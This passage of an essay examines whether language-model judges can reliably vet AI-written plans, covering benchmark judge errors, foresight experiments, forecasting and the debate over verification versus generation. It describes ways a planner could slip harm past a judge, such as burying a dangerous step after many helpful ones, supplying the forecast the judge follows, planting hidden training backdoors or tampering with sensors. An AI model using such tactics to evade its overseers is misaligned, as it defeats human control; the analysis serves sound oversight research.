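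Judges made mistakes even about things stated in the text they were given. They sometimes preferred an agent that declined a harmful request because it "lacked the tools" to one that declined on principle, apparently mistaking the excuse for honesty. In long runs, they often failed to penalise a safety violation that came after a series of harmless and helpful steps. A planner that put its one dangerous step after twenty useful ones would benefit from this, whether or not it did so deliberately. Judges also rewarded unnecessary tool use as if it were effort, and when a user changed a request partway through, weaker judges gave credit for completing the original one.

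Accuracy also fell as the combined length of the two runs in a pair increased. It was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The drop may be less alarming than it sounds. No single run in the collection exceeds 30,000 tokens and most are far shorter, so probably few pairs pass 32,000, and only those made of unusually long runs. None of these are safety pairs, since the two longest safety runs total about 22,000 tokens. They come from planning and recovery from errors, where the longest runs may also have been the most difficult.

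More recent models have judged much longer records well. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), human annotators labelled each step in recorded runs of agents operating a computer, across 305 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models then read each run in a single request averaging about 145,000 tokens, mostly screenshots. The researchers scored the models' labels against the human ones out of 100, penalising both misses and false alarms. The strongest model scored 94.3 on whether a step had completed part of the task, close to a second human annotator's 97.6. Length alone evidently doesn't prevent a current model from judging accurately when it reads one run at a time.

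The same judge, however, scored 61.9 on whether part of the task was feasible, while the second human scored 91.6. The judges were too optimistic, and more reasoning made this worse. People marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible, while the strongest model marked 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% with the maximum amount. The researchers suspect that feasibility is harder to judge because a missing menu option may turn up in a submenu that nobody has opened. The study covered ordinary computer tasks and did not test safety, but a judge of plans will constantly face questions about feasibility. The record usually shows whether something was done, but feasibility depends partly on things the record doesn't show.

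### Outcomes on which people have no settled view

Most of these studies evaluate a model's judgments by how well they agree with people's. This is reasonable for deciding whether an answer encourages violence, because almost everyone would label the clear cases the same way. It works less well as plans become more unlike anything people have had to decide about before.

A medical ethicist trained MedEthEx, an early system, by working through cases such as a patient who refuses treatment and saying which response was right. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that the system could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it approximated the one who had trained it. Medical ethicists disagree about principles as well as cases, so high agreement with one of them would not show whether she was right and the others wrong.

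A plan's description could plainly state that the plan would permanently transfer a country's courts to an AI system, or alter human biology so that people live for 300 years and rarely have children. A researcher could collect labels from a thousand people, but many of them would be reacting to the idea for the first time, and different wording might change their answers. If they split evenly, a judge would agree with half of them whether it approved or rejected the plan. If they mostly agree, it may only be because none of them has thought about the plan for long.

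People's first reactions to a policy usually matter less because they can live with it for a while and change their minds, but an irreversible plan removes that chance. The most important labels would come from people who had seen the results, and by then it would be too late to use those labels to stop the plan.

Existing benchmarks reveal little about how well models judge disputed cases, partly because careful researchers remove them. Wang and colleagues discarded a case when a panel of models could not settle which agent run was better, even after a further review. Iranmanesh and colleagues deleted requests on which their regional checkers gave conflicting verdicts. Both decisions make the labels more trustworthy, but a high score then describes a judge's performance only on questions that already had an agreed answer.

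Models answer contested questions, but their answers can change when a new version comes out. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two ethical dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, which roughly means it gave more weight to total benefit and less to individual rights. A company that replaced an older judge model with a newer one could change its policy on sacrificing a few people for the benefit of many without anyone deciding to.

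One reply is that a judge doesn't need a view on such questions, because it could reject any plan that states an irreversible change to institutions or populations, or refer the plan to people with the authority to decide. Noticing that a plan permanently abolishes a court is much easier than deciding whether the country would be better off without it. People who disagree about whether a change is desirable can also agree on whether it is irreversible, so human labels become a usable standard again. A developer could write several hundred plans, have annotators mark the ones with irreversible changes, and count how many of those the judge approves.

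This is a good reply, and it may be enough for a judge that only blocks plans. But refusing to act can also be irreversible. If the wheat disease would otherwise cause a famine, rejecting every drastic remedy would have permanent consequences, and a model with a strong omission bias may reject them too readily. Referring the plan to people avoids this. They may have no settled view either, but they would at least have time to form one, and they have a better claim than a language model to make the decision.

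A judge's reply also depends on how the plan is described. It can ask people to review an extinction only if the plan's author mentions the extinction or the judge thinks of it.

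## Can language models foresee consequences that nobody has stated?

One way to test foresight is to give a model the same decision twice, once with a consequence stated and once with it left out. If the model chooses well only when the consequence is stated, the fault probably lies in its predictions rather than its values. Yang and colleagues ran many such comparisons on Jev, a commercial model that reads a situation and a list of options and returns a probability for each. Jev writes no reasoning before it answers, so its failures may not carry over to models that do. It is still a good place to start because the experiments separate prediction from evaluation unusually cleanly.

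### The same decision with and without a prediction

In Yang and colleagues' terms, supplying the missing prediction turns a decision that requires simulation into one that requires only evaluation. A model can get a simulation decision right by luck, so for each task the researchers defined a "surface shortcut", a simple rule that picks whatever looks most relevant without predicting anything. They called a decision "misleading" if the shortcut picks a wrong option. Success on those decisions is much harder to attribute to luck. For a judge of plans, the equivalent shortcut might be to approve anything that sounds as if it serves the stated goal, such as a fungus that destroys the cause of a wheat disease.

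Jev can reject some tempting wrong answers. It chose correctly on 99% of 150 questions modeled on a well-known puzzle, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Jev was given the candidate answers and could check each one against the question, so it didn't have to predict anything.

The researchers' matrix games do require a prediction. Jev plays as Row against an opponent called Column, whom the input describes as rational and informed. Each player picks one of three actions without seeing the other's choice, and a table gives both payoffs for every combination. Here are two of Row's actions in one game, with Row's payoff first in each cell:

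| Row's action | Column plays X | Column plays Y | Column plays Z | Row's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 54, 21 | 2, 9 | 83, 34 | 46.3 |
| C | 86, 56 | 85, 0 | 62, 99 | 77.7 |

Z gives Column the highest payoff whatever Row does, so a rational Column will play Z. Row should then play B, which gives Row 83, compared with 62 for C and 12 for A. The shortcut leads to C because C has the highest average payoff, but that average depends on two moves that Column has no reason to make. Given only the table, Jev put a probability of 0.79 on C and 0.13 on B. When the input also stated Column's move, Jev put 0.96 on B.

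Jev was right in 33% of 90 misleading games, no better than chance. When given Column's move, it was right 98% of the time. Telling it to first rule out moves that Column would never make hardly helped.

Yet Jev could usually make the missing prediction. When asked in a separate call what Column would do, it was right 90% of the time. But it didn't use this knowledge when it chose its own move. It did no better in the games where its separate prediction was right (32%) than in those where it was wrong (35%). When the researchers had a program write Jev's prediction into the input of a second call, accuracy rose to 94%. The prediction was wrong in 26 of these calls, and in 24 of them Jev chose the best reply to the wrong prediction.

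So Jev's verdict mostly follows whatever forecast it is given. That is useful if someone honest and competent writes the forecast, but if the planner writes it, the planner may largely decide the verdict.

### Washing the knife first

The other main experiment used ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. One task is to put a clean butterknife in a drawer. Jev picks up a dirty butterknife and carries it straight to the drawer without first going to the sink, which the task doesn't mention. Playing alone, Jev solved 31% of 134 games.

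Yang and colleagues then had a program try every available command in a copy of the game before each decision and show Jev what would happen. When Jev saw the game's next message beside each command, it solved 59% of the games. When the program also listed the new commands that each one would make possible, such as cleaning the knife, Jev solved 87%. A simple word-matching rule with the same information solved only 13% of the 134 games, so Jev was contributing judgement about the outcomes.

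Asking Jev for a prediction first helped less here than in the matrix games. Jev always named the right next step when the task was to clean a butterknife and put it in the drawer, but only 33% of the time when the task was to put a clean butterknife in the drawer. Otherwise, it skipped the washing. Jev still scored 33% on the misleading steps when its own prediction was added to the input, but 92% when the correct prediction was added. A separate call for the prediction helps a model use forecasts it can already make, but doesn't correct those it gets wrong.

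Descriptions of plans are often closer to the second wording, in that they name the desired result, such as healthy wheat, and say little about what happens on the way. In the separate calls, the researchers also knew which missing piece to ask about ("what will Column play?"), and a judge of plans often won't know this.

These experiments cover one version of one model. The lookahead also relied on an exact copy of the game and went only one command ahead. A program can predict the effects of a plan just as exactly when the plan is written in a formal language with known rules, but nobody has an exact simulation of a wheat-growing region.

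### Models that reason before they predict

Reasoning models might do better, since they can make a prediction and then use it in the same answer. *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models with reasoning turned on, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations expand, trade and fight over hundreds of turns.

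The researchers saved a game and continued it both with and without one change, such as a different amount of money in a civilization's treasury or a different attitude toward a neighbour. The models read the game's recent history and a description of the change, then predicted quantities such as military strength. The difference between the two continuations is close to the true effect of the change, though chance events in the game add some noise.

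In the main setting, ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than chance. The best, Opus 5, got about a third of the way from the baseline to the highest score that Li and colleagues thought achievable. The models did much worse on size. If d is the true effect and d̂ the predicted one, the score is

Capture = 1 − Σ|d̂ − d| / Σ|d|

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. If a change raises a quantity by 10 and a model predicts a rise of 25, it scores 1 − 15/10 = −0.5 for that effect. It would have scored higher if it had predicted no effect, even though it got the direction right. In the main setting, all eleven models scored below zero, from −0.65 to −0.08 for Opus 5.

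The negative scores came from the models overreacting. Noise in the game can't explain them, because a forecast of no effect scores 0 however noisy the game is. The models shifted their forecasts about as much after placebo changes, which had little or no relevant effect, as after real ones. Depending on the model, 17% to 35% of the predictions that got the direction right were more than twice the true size.

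A judge that behaves like this would tend to exaggerate the importance of anything a plan mentions. It could overrate the promised harvest and also raise alarms about trivial side effects, so overreacting does not make it cautious.

Li and colleagues also gave Sol tools and a manual containing the game's rules and regularities from 447 other game worlds. Its score for size rose from −0.60 to +0.13, and it reacted far less to placebos than to real changes. Sol evidently reasoned well enough to use this knowledge once it had it. Ecologists have similar but less complete knowledge of fungi and grasses. A plan to hand a country's courts to an AI system has no comparable set of earlier cases to learn from.

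Sol also improved when it wrote a small simulation of the game and ran it 50 times instead of reasoning freely, though that comparison used only 30 decision points. In the main test, Opus 5 and Sol used medium reasoning effort and were tested on a tenth of the benchmark. More effort or newer models might raise the scores. But the models did only part of a judge's work, because the researchers had already chosen which quantities to ask about.

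### Which programs will a change break?

Researchers can use software to set a test in which the model has to name the affected things itself. A company may run dozens of programs that depend on each other. When an agent edits one of them, that program's tests may pass while another program that relied on the old behaviour stops working. In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict a change's "blast set", the set of components that the change breaks.

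They compared their trained model with a standard method that follows a map of known dependencies and marks everything connected to the change. They scored both by F1, which penalises missed breakages and false warnings and has a maximum of 1. On held-out artificial systems, the standard method scored 0.431 and the trained model averaged 0.571. For example, if seven components break and you name seven, four of them correctly, your F1 is 0.571. The model is useful, but anyone relying on its list alone would be surprised fairly often.

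The map did better on dependencies that it recorded, but the model caught some breakages caused by connections missing from the map. On real software libraries, predictions of such breakages were poor, with an F1 of 0.142 that rose to 0.198 when the input also showed how each program used the part that was changing. Some of the error is description error, which even a perfect predictor would make if it read only the map and the change.

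The model had only 3 billion parameters, so its scores don't show how well the largest models would do. They are better evidence that training on observed consequences helps. Su and colleagues made changes to systems they could restore, ran the systems, recorded what broke and trained the model on the results. Their main training sets each contained 360 such records. Researchers can't collect records this way for the release of a fungus, because they can't restore the grasslands after each attempt.

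Imperfect forecasts can still be worth acting on. Su and colleagues calculate that an agent should update a program in advance whenever its chance of breaking exceeds the loss from updating divided by the loss from a breakage. If the loss from a breakage is 20 times the loss from updating, a 5% chance is enough. The same rule would justify extra trials of the fungus on a small suspicion about grasses, but only if the judge already has that suspicion.

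### Giving the model a simulator

Jev did so well with simulated outcomes that it might help to give a judge a simulator and let it investigate. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. The models solved puzzles, moved through rooms and controlled a robot arm. In one condition they could try any action in an exact copy of the environment before committing to it.

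Average success fell for six of the nine models when they had the simulator, and rose slightly for two. GPT-5, which used the simulator in about a fifth of the tasks, went from 47% to 48%, though it improved more on one puzzle about crossing ice without falling in (77% to 89%). Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly every task and dropped from 35% to 27%. Results got even worse when the researchers required the models to use the simulator.

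Some agents simulated repeatedly without making progress, or misread what they saw. Others settled on an answer first and used the simulator to confirm it. Qian and colleagues suggest that an agent should simulate several rival guesses and compare them. A judge that asks only whether the fungus will cure the wheat might miss effects outside the field, even if it simulates the field perfectly.

The ALFWorld result seems to conflict with this one, but in ALFWorld a program simulated every option and wrote down the outcomes, so Jev never had to decide what to simulate or when to stop. This works when there are few options and the relevant outcomes appear within a step or so. The models in Qian and colleagues' study are now fairly old, and current ones may use simulators better.

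### Ideas that looked good on paper

Research proposals are plans too, and people sometimes carry them out and measure the results. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for language-model research. Each researcher chose a topic and received a random idea from it. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers each spent about 100 hours on their project and wrote a short paper. Expert reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the finished work.

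Reviewers in an earlier study had scored the same ideas as proposals. On a 1-to-10 scale for effectiveness, the AI's ideas averaged 6.0 and the human ideas 4.8. After execution, the AI's average fell to 4.1 and the human average stayed at 4.8. The AI's ideas then scored lower than the human ideas on every measure, but with so few projects this reversal was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. The AI's scores fell more than the human scores did, and that difference was statistically significant.

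The scores before and after come from different reviews of different material. Reviewers may be harsher on finished projects, but that would have lowered the effectiveness score of the human ideas too, and that score barely changed. Across individual ideas, the two sets of scores were mostly weakly correlated. Reviewers of the finished projects considered more factors and found weaknesses the earlier reviewers had missed.

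This study shows that experts can overrate one author's plans in particular when they can read only the text. A model judge that agreed perfectly with those experts would have overrated the same plans, so high agreement with people about untried plans is weak evidence that a judge can foresee how those plans will turn out. The study didn't test any model as a judge, however, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was hardly more capable than the experts who read its proposals.

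*SciPredict* (2026) tested whether models could predict the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Models were right 14% to 26% of the time and human experts about 20%, so some models beat the experts. But the experts were much better at judging which of their predictions to trust. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered hard to predict without running the experiment, and about 80% on those they considered predictable. The models stayed near 20% in both cases, and their stated confidence was no more informative.

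That difference matters for a judge that is meant to refer difficult plans to people. Even a poor forecaster can be useful if it can identify which of its forecasts are guesses. On this evidence, a model couldn't identify which plans to refer.

Training seems to help models predict outcomes when the choice is narrow. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters is given two research ideas with the same goal and predicts which will score higher on a public benchmark. Training on past results raised its accuracy from 20% to 77%, higher than that of much larger models. (Guessing should give about 50%, so the 20% probably has a cause besides ignorance, such as answers in an unusable form.) A predictor this small could also serve as a reward in training, with all the risks of training against a judge. However,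 it only predicts which idea will do better on a measure somebody has already chosen, and does not predict the idea's other effects.

### Models are now very good at forecasting events

Forecasting tournaments suggest that language models are not weak at foresight in general, despite the results of the studies so far. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. One question was whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

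ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, had an average squared error of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026. Models had probably caught up by July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one from Cassi AI ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets.

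Some forecasters dispute the comparison. The institute extrapolates from predictions that the superforecasters made in 2024, and admits that this becomes less reliable with time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the result, objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. *AI forecasting in 2026* also notes that Metaculus's professional forecasters beat bots in four quarterly comparisons up to mid-2025, and still led individual bots on a later leaderboard. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, likens recent tournament wins to exhibition matches but concludes that AI systems are now close to skilled people.

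Another objection, more relevant to judging plans, is that a judge of a plan an AI system has just written would have no market price to rely on. Systems on ForecastBench can see the current price for many questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found none that demonstrably beat the price, after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median didn't either. Markets are hard to beat, so this is not in itself a sign of poor forecasting.

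Even with these caveats, language models have an impressive record of prediction. Good research tools let them base a forecast on more evidence than a person could read in the same time, and a model judging a plan could use the same tools.

### An effect that nobody asks about

Forecasting tournaments give forecasters the questions to answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes consulting an AI forecaster about a project to end colds and other respiratory infections. The human user first had to make the question precise, and asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within five minutes, the AI had read up on the subject and answered 7%, noting that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that many people wouldn't bother with a daily nasal spray.

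This is a sensible forecast of whether the project will reach its goal. A judge would also need to know what else the project might do, which the question didn't cover.

Forecasting is easier when the event is named, because the forecaster knows what to research. If a current system were asked whether the engineered fungus will be growing on wild grasses within three years of its release, it could look up which plants related fungi infect and how far their spores travel, and it might well give a high probability. The judge in the original example was not given such a question.

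Completeness is also a much stricter standard than average accuracy. Suppose a plan has 20 effects that matter, and a judge has a 95% chance of thinking of each one, independently of the others. The chance that it thinks of all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. In a tournament, one bad answer among 20 good ones lowers a forecaster's average only slightly. But a judge that correctly predicts the harvest, the cost and the price of bread can still be badly wrong about the fungus if it misses a single effect worth −120.

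One reply is that a model can write the questions as well as answer them. Toby Shevlane, who co-founded the forecasting company Mantic, claims in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models already do this. A judge could generate several hundred questions about a plan, research each one and combine the answers. This would be slower than returning a score, but releasing the wrong fungus would be much worse than the delay. It seems likely to catch many effects that a quick verdict would miss, probably including the effect on wild grasses.

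It is harder to establish how many effects the judge would still miss. Su and colleagues could count missed breakages because they ran the whole system and saw everything that broke. With most plans, people can only compare the judge's questions with the effects they know about. If the planner understands biology better than anyone else, the judge's questions and the known effects may both leave out the effect that matters.

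### Forecasts about plans that nobody adopts

A judge also has to make conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if people release the fungus. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found models significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the article thought models were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but expected gradual improvement. They were planning a better test.

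These forecasts are hard to score because people act on them. Suppose a judge gives a 60% chance that the fungus will infect wild grasses if released, and people therefore don't release it. The squared error of a forecast is (p − y)², where p is the probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Since the fungus was never released, y has no value and the error can't be calculated. A prediction market would refund everyone's bets. The judge may have prevented an extinction or caused people to abandon a good wheat treatment, and its record would be the same in both cases.

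People can only check the judge's forecasts against the outcomes of plans that were approved. Over time, they could learn whether disaster follows about 2% of the plans to which the judge gives a 2% chance of disaster. They would learn almost nothing about the accuracy of its 60% estimates, because plans judged that risky would rarely be approved.

Even a forecast that can be scored may not measure the effect of an action. Suppose wheat disease is severe in half of all years, and governments release the fungus in 90% of severe years but only 10% of mild ones. The fungus helps in both kinds of year, cutting the chance of a bad harvest from 60% to 40% in severe years and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Because most releases happen in severe years, the chance of a bad harvest is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 5% = 36.5% with a release and 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15% without one. A forecaster could get both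 probabilities exactly right and still make the fungus look harmful.

The judge needs the causal effect, meaning the difference the release makes with everything else held fixed. In this example it is a fall from 35% to 22.5%, averaged over the two kinds of year. A forecaster can approximate it by making a separate conditional forecast for each combination of relevant circumstances, such as severe disease with a wet spring. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which are too many for people to forecast but manageable for a model. Astral Codex Ten mentions that at least one company tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method also depends on somebody listing the right circumstances.

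Games avoid the scoring problem because researchers can reload a saved game and change one thing. The Forecasting Research Institute and Li and colleagues both use Freeciv for this reason. In their results, models that were good at ordinary forecasts were not reliably good at predicting the effects of interventions. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at forecasting how quantities would develop, but it was worse than Sol at predicting whether an intervention would raise or lower them.

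Freeciv is much simpler than a wheat-growing region, so these results might not transfer. Li and colleagues found, though, that models with high overall scores in the game also tended to do well on real forecasting leaderboards, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.95. Each of those comparisons involved only four to six models, and the leaderboards mostly score ordinary forecasts. To test whether game scores also track skill at predicting the effects of interventions, researchers would need real cases in which they know what would have happened without the intervention. Randomised trials can provide some for medicines and small policies, but not for a fungus that spreads everywhere once released.

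## Is a plan easier to check than to devise when its author is more capable?

A judge that overlooks some effects of a plan might still have an advantage over the planner, because checking work usually takes less skill than doing it. A person who can't solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one in a few minutes. If plans are like sudokus in this way, a judge could check the plans of a planner more capable than itself. Researchers have argued about this for years, and much of the disagreement concerns which claim about a plan the judge has to check.

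### Why checking often takes less skill

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, hoped that AI systems would do most of the research on making AI safe while people checked the results. This saves effort only if evaluation is easier than generation, which he thinks is true in most fields. Football fans can see who is winning a match they could never play in, shoppers can compare smartphones without knowing how to make one, and employers assess their staff in far less time than the work takes.

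His most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. But if each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, which is roughly the conference's usual rate, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time. At 77% agreement, each would still reject nearly half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees did much better on accepting the highest-rated papers (94%), so the reviews clearly contain information, but a judge with this record would be a poor guard against harmful plans.

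Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, makes the stronger claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that verification in research and development is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". When a reader asked for examples, he said that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise important new ideas without being able to produce them. He also thought it much easier to verify that someone has built a good graphics chip than to build one, especially if you can run experiments on it.

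Another reader agreed that checking is easier than planning, but not that it is generally easy enough. Suppose a plan takes a skill of 100 to devise and 60 to check. A judge with a skill of 70 can check it but could not have devised it. If a better planner writes plans that take 150 to devise and 90 to check, the judge can no longer check them, even though checking is still much easier than devising. Leike limits his own claim in this way. He says that people with AI assistance have an advantage over "similarly smart" AI generators, and he does not expect his method to scale indefinitely.

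Leike also lists exceptions. It is easier to write your signature than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature. Work designed to deceive can be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a hidden weakness in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. Leike is unsure how much easier evaluation is when reviewers can't safely run the code they are reviewing. In that case, he says, it might be easier to rewrite the code than to find a hidden flaw. Judges of plans are often in the same position because nobody can try the plan first, and a judge weaker than the planner can't rewrite it.

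### Designs that work for reasons nobody understands

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a revised version of a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky argues that people can't inspect the output of a system smarter than they are and determine whether its consequences will be good. He gives two reasons: the system considers options that people would never think of, and its output acts through a world that they only partly understand. He thinks this is true almost by definition, because if people could work out every effect of an AI's plan before it acted, the AI would have to be much weaker than people in that field.

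His example is somebody from the thirteenth century who is shown a correct design for an air conditioner. They could not work out why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics that they don't know.

They could still check that it works, without understanding how, by switching it on and feeling the cold air. Checking that it does nothing else would be much harder. From around 1930, refrigerators and air conditioners used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which replaced more dangerous chemicals. Anybody could confirm that CFCs cooled a room and did not poison the people in it. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. For more than forty years, people had correctly verified the claims they thought to check, but they had not thought to check for this harm.

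Yudkowsky's conclusion is still stronger than his argument supports. People can put a limit on the damage a plan could do without knowing all its effects. Someone who doesn't understand an experiment may be satisfied that it will stay inside a sealed laboratory. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that such a limited plan couldn't achieve a "pivotal act", his term for a step drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He claims that people couldn't check any output of an advanced AI that was powerful enough to do this.

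Christiano calls the claim that people couldn't verify such outputs "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He expects AI systems to transform the world largely because they are fast and cheap, well before they understand much of it better than people do. If he is right, judges may face only a modest capability gap during that period.

But in a footnote to *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano concedes that many bad actions have no consequences that people could recognise for many years. He adds that an AI might tamper with sensors in ways so unfamiliar that people wouldn't recognise the tampering, however long they examined the proposed actions. Plans that involve such actions would be the hardest to judge.

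### A program that halts

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected to the general principle in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks people believe it because they are thinking of problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Such a program can be a line or two long, but no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

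Christiano replied that a customer who asks for a program that halts and receives one he can't understand can send it back and ask for another. He compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the customer could just ask for a taller one.

A plan is often easier to check when its author supplies evidence with it. A commenter gives the example of multiplying two large primes and showing someone only the result. That person would find it very hard to confirm that the number is the product of exactly two primes, because they would have to find the factors. If they also had the two primes, a computer could quickly confirm that both are prime and multiply them. A judge could similarly require planners to supply evidence and reject any plan that arrives without it.

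Another commenter pointed out that, if the question is fixed, checking an answer can't be harder than finding it, because the checker can ignore any evidence it was given and work out the answer from scratch. But a judge that is less capable than the planner can't repeat the planner's work, so this doesn't help it.

Wentworth's main reply was that whoever devises a solution may be looking for one that fools the checker. Sending back doubtful plans doesn't help if the harmful plan looks fine. He argued that reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If they faced a death sentence for missing one, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that, with the same penalty for errors, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He said that people need only a meaningful chance of catching fraud to delegate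 work to AI, and that they already have it.

Whether a meaningful chance of catching a harmful plan is enough depends on how much harm the plan would do. If 10 of 1,000 plans are harmful and the judge catches 90% of those, one harmful plan gets through. That may be acceptable if the plan is a software change that people can undo, but not if it is to release a fungus that eliminates several species of grass. The chance of getting caught deters people partly because they have something to lose, whereas an AI planner may have nothing to lose.

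In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later gave his best guess about why they disagree. He thinks Christiano believes that verifying solutions is generally "easy" in some sense, not just easier than generating them. Another objection in the wider dispute was that much of the difficulty in many fields lies in knowing which questions to ask and what to pay attention to. If so, a judge needs much of the planner's expertise before it can begin to check a plan, as in the wheat fungus example.

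### Showing a harm and showing that there is none

Christiano's best reply is that a real flaw, even a hidden one, is usually easy to confirm once somebody points to it. He admits that it is extremely hard to tell whether software has a security problem, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. Leike makes the same point about a model that finds bugs in a talk called *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. If the model identifies a line of code and an input that makes it go wrong, a person can check that claim much more easily than they could find the bug.

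Christiano asked for an example of a vulnerability that is still hard to confirm after someone explains it. He had looked at entries to a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C programs, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick quickly once someone pointed it out. Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice counterexamples even if they were common, so not having seen any is very weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an hour to recognise, then 10 hours, then 100. He said that when people disagree about whether a flaw is real, someone can settle it by attacking the system.

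Another participant pointed out that approving a plan requires a reason to believe that no problems remain, which this argument doesn't provide. People can ask an AI to find a problem, fix it and ask again, but repeating this doesn't by itself give them that reason. Christiano had already left the discussion, so he didn't answer.

The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let H(p, e) mean that plan p causes serious harm in circumstances e. Then

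- "this plan can cause serious harm" means that H(p, e) is true for at least one e
- "this plan causes no serious harm" means that H(p, e) is false for every e

A single example is enough to establish the first claim but not the second. In the fungus case, a few seasons of trials could show that the plan cures the wheat, and one tray of infected grass in a greenhouse could show that it endangers wild plants. But to show that it causes no serious harm, researchers would have to consider every wild plant the spores might reach, the animals that eat those plants, and the ways the fungus might evolve.

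Computer scientists study a similar difference between two classes of yes-or-no questions. A question is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It is in *co-NP* if every "no" answer has such a proof. ("Short" and "quickly" mean that the length and the time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.)

Suppose a box has 100 switches, a lamp and a full wiring diagram. The question "Does some setting of the switches light the lamp?" is in NP, because a setting that lights it proves the answer is yes. That same setting would prove the answer is no to "Does the lamp stay off in every setting?", which puts this second question in co-NP. If the lamp does always stay off, there may be no obvious way to prove it except to try all 2^100 settings, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion settings per second. Most computer scientists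 believe that some questions in co-NP have no short proof of "yes", though nobody has proved this.

A critic of a plan has to find only one circumstance in which it would cause serious harm, while a judge that approves the plan has to rule out all such circumstances. A commenter on Wentworth's post called the problem of checking that a plan contains no hidden dangerous message "more co-NPish than NP-ish". The commenter thought that checking whether some actions are the first half of a plan to take over the world might be harder still, more like working out who will win a complicated board game, where each move depends on every possible reply.

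The analogy has limits. A computer can test any proposed switch setting against the wiring diagram, but no such diagram exists for an ecosystem, so H(p, e) may be hard to determine even after somebody has named e. If a critic tells a judge that the spores will infect a particular grass, the judge may not know whether to believe the claim. Christiano's examples involve software, where you can demonstrate a flaw by exploiting it. Researchers would need a greenhouse and some time to demonstrate a flaw in the fungus plan, and they might need decades for slower effects.

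The definitions also describe whole classes of questions, which may include many easy ones. If no wire connects the lamp to the battery, you can see at once that no setting will light it. A plan to test the fungus only inside a sealed greenhouse might have a similarly short argument for its safety. This supports Christiano's idea of sending back plans that are hard to check, provided the planner can find a checkable plan that is still worth carrying out. Yudkowsky thinks the planner can't find one in the most important cases.

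People also accept small risks, so they rarely need to rule out every circumstance. If someone tries 3,000 random settings and the lamp never lights, they can be 95% confident that it lights in fewer than about 0.1% of settings. This is useful if the settings that occur in practice are equally random, but it offers little protection against a planner that has deliberately chosen a harmful setting, because 0.1% of 2^100 settings is still more than 10^27.

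### When a program does the checking

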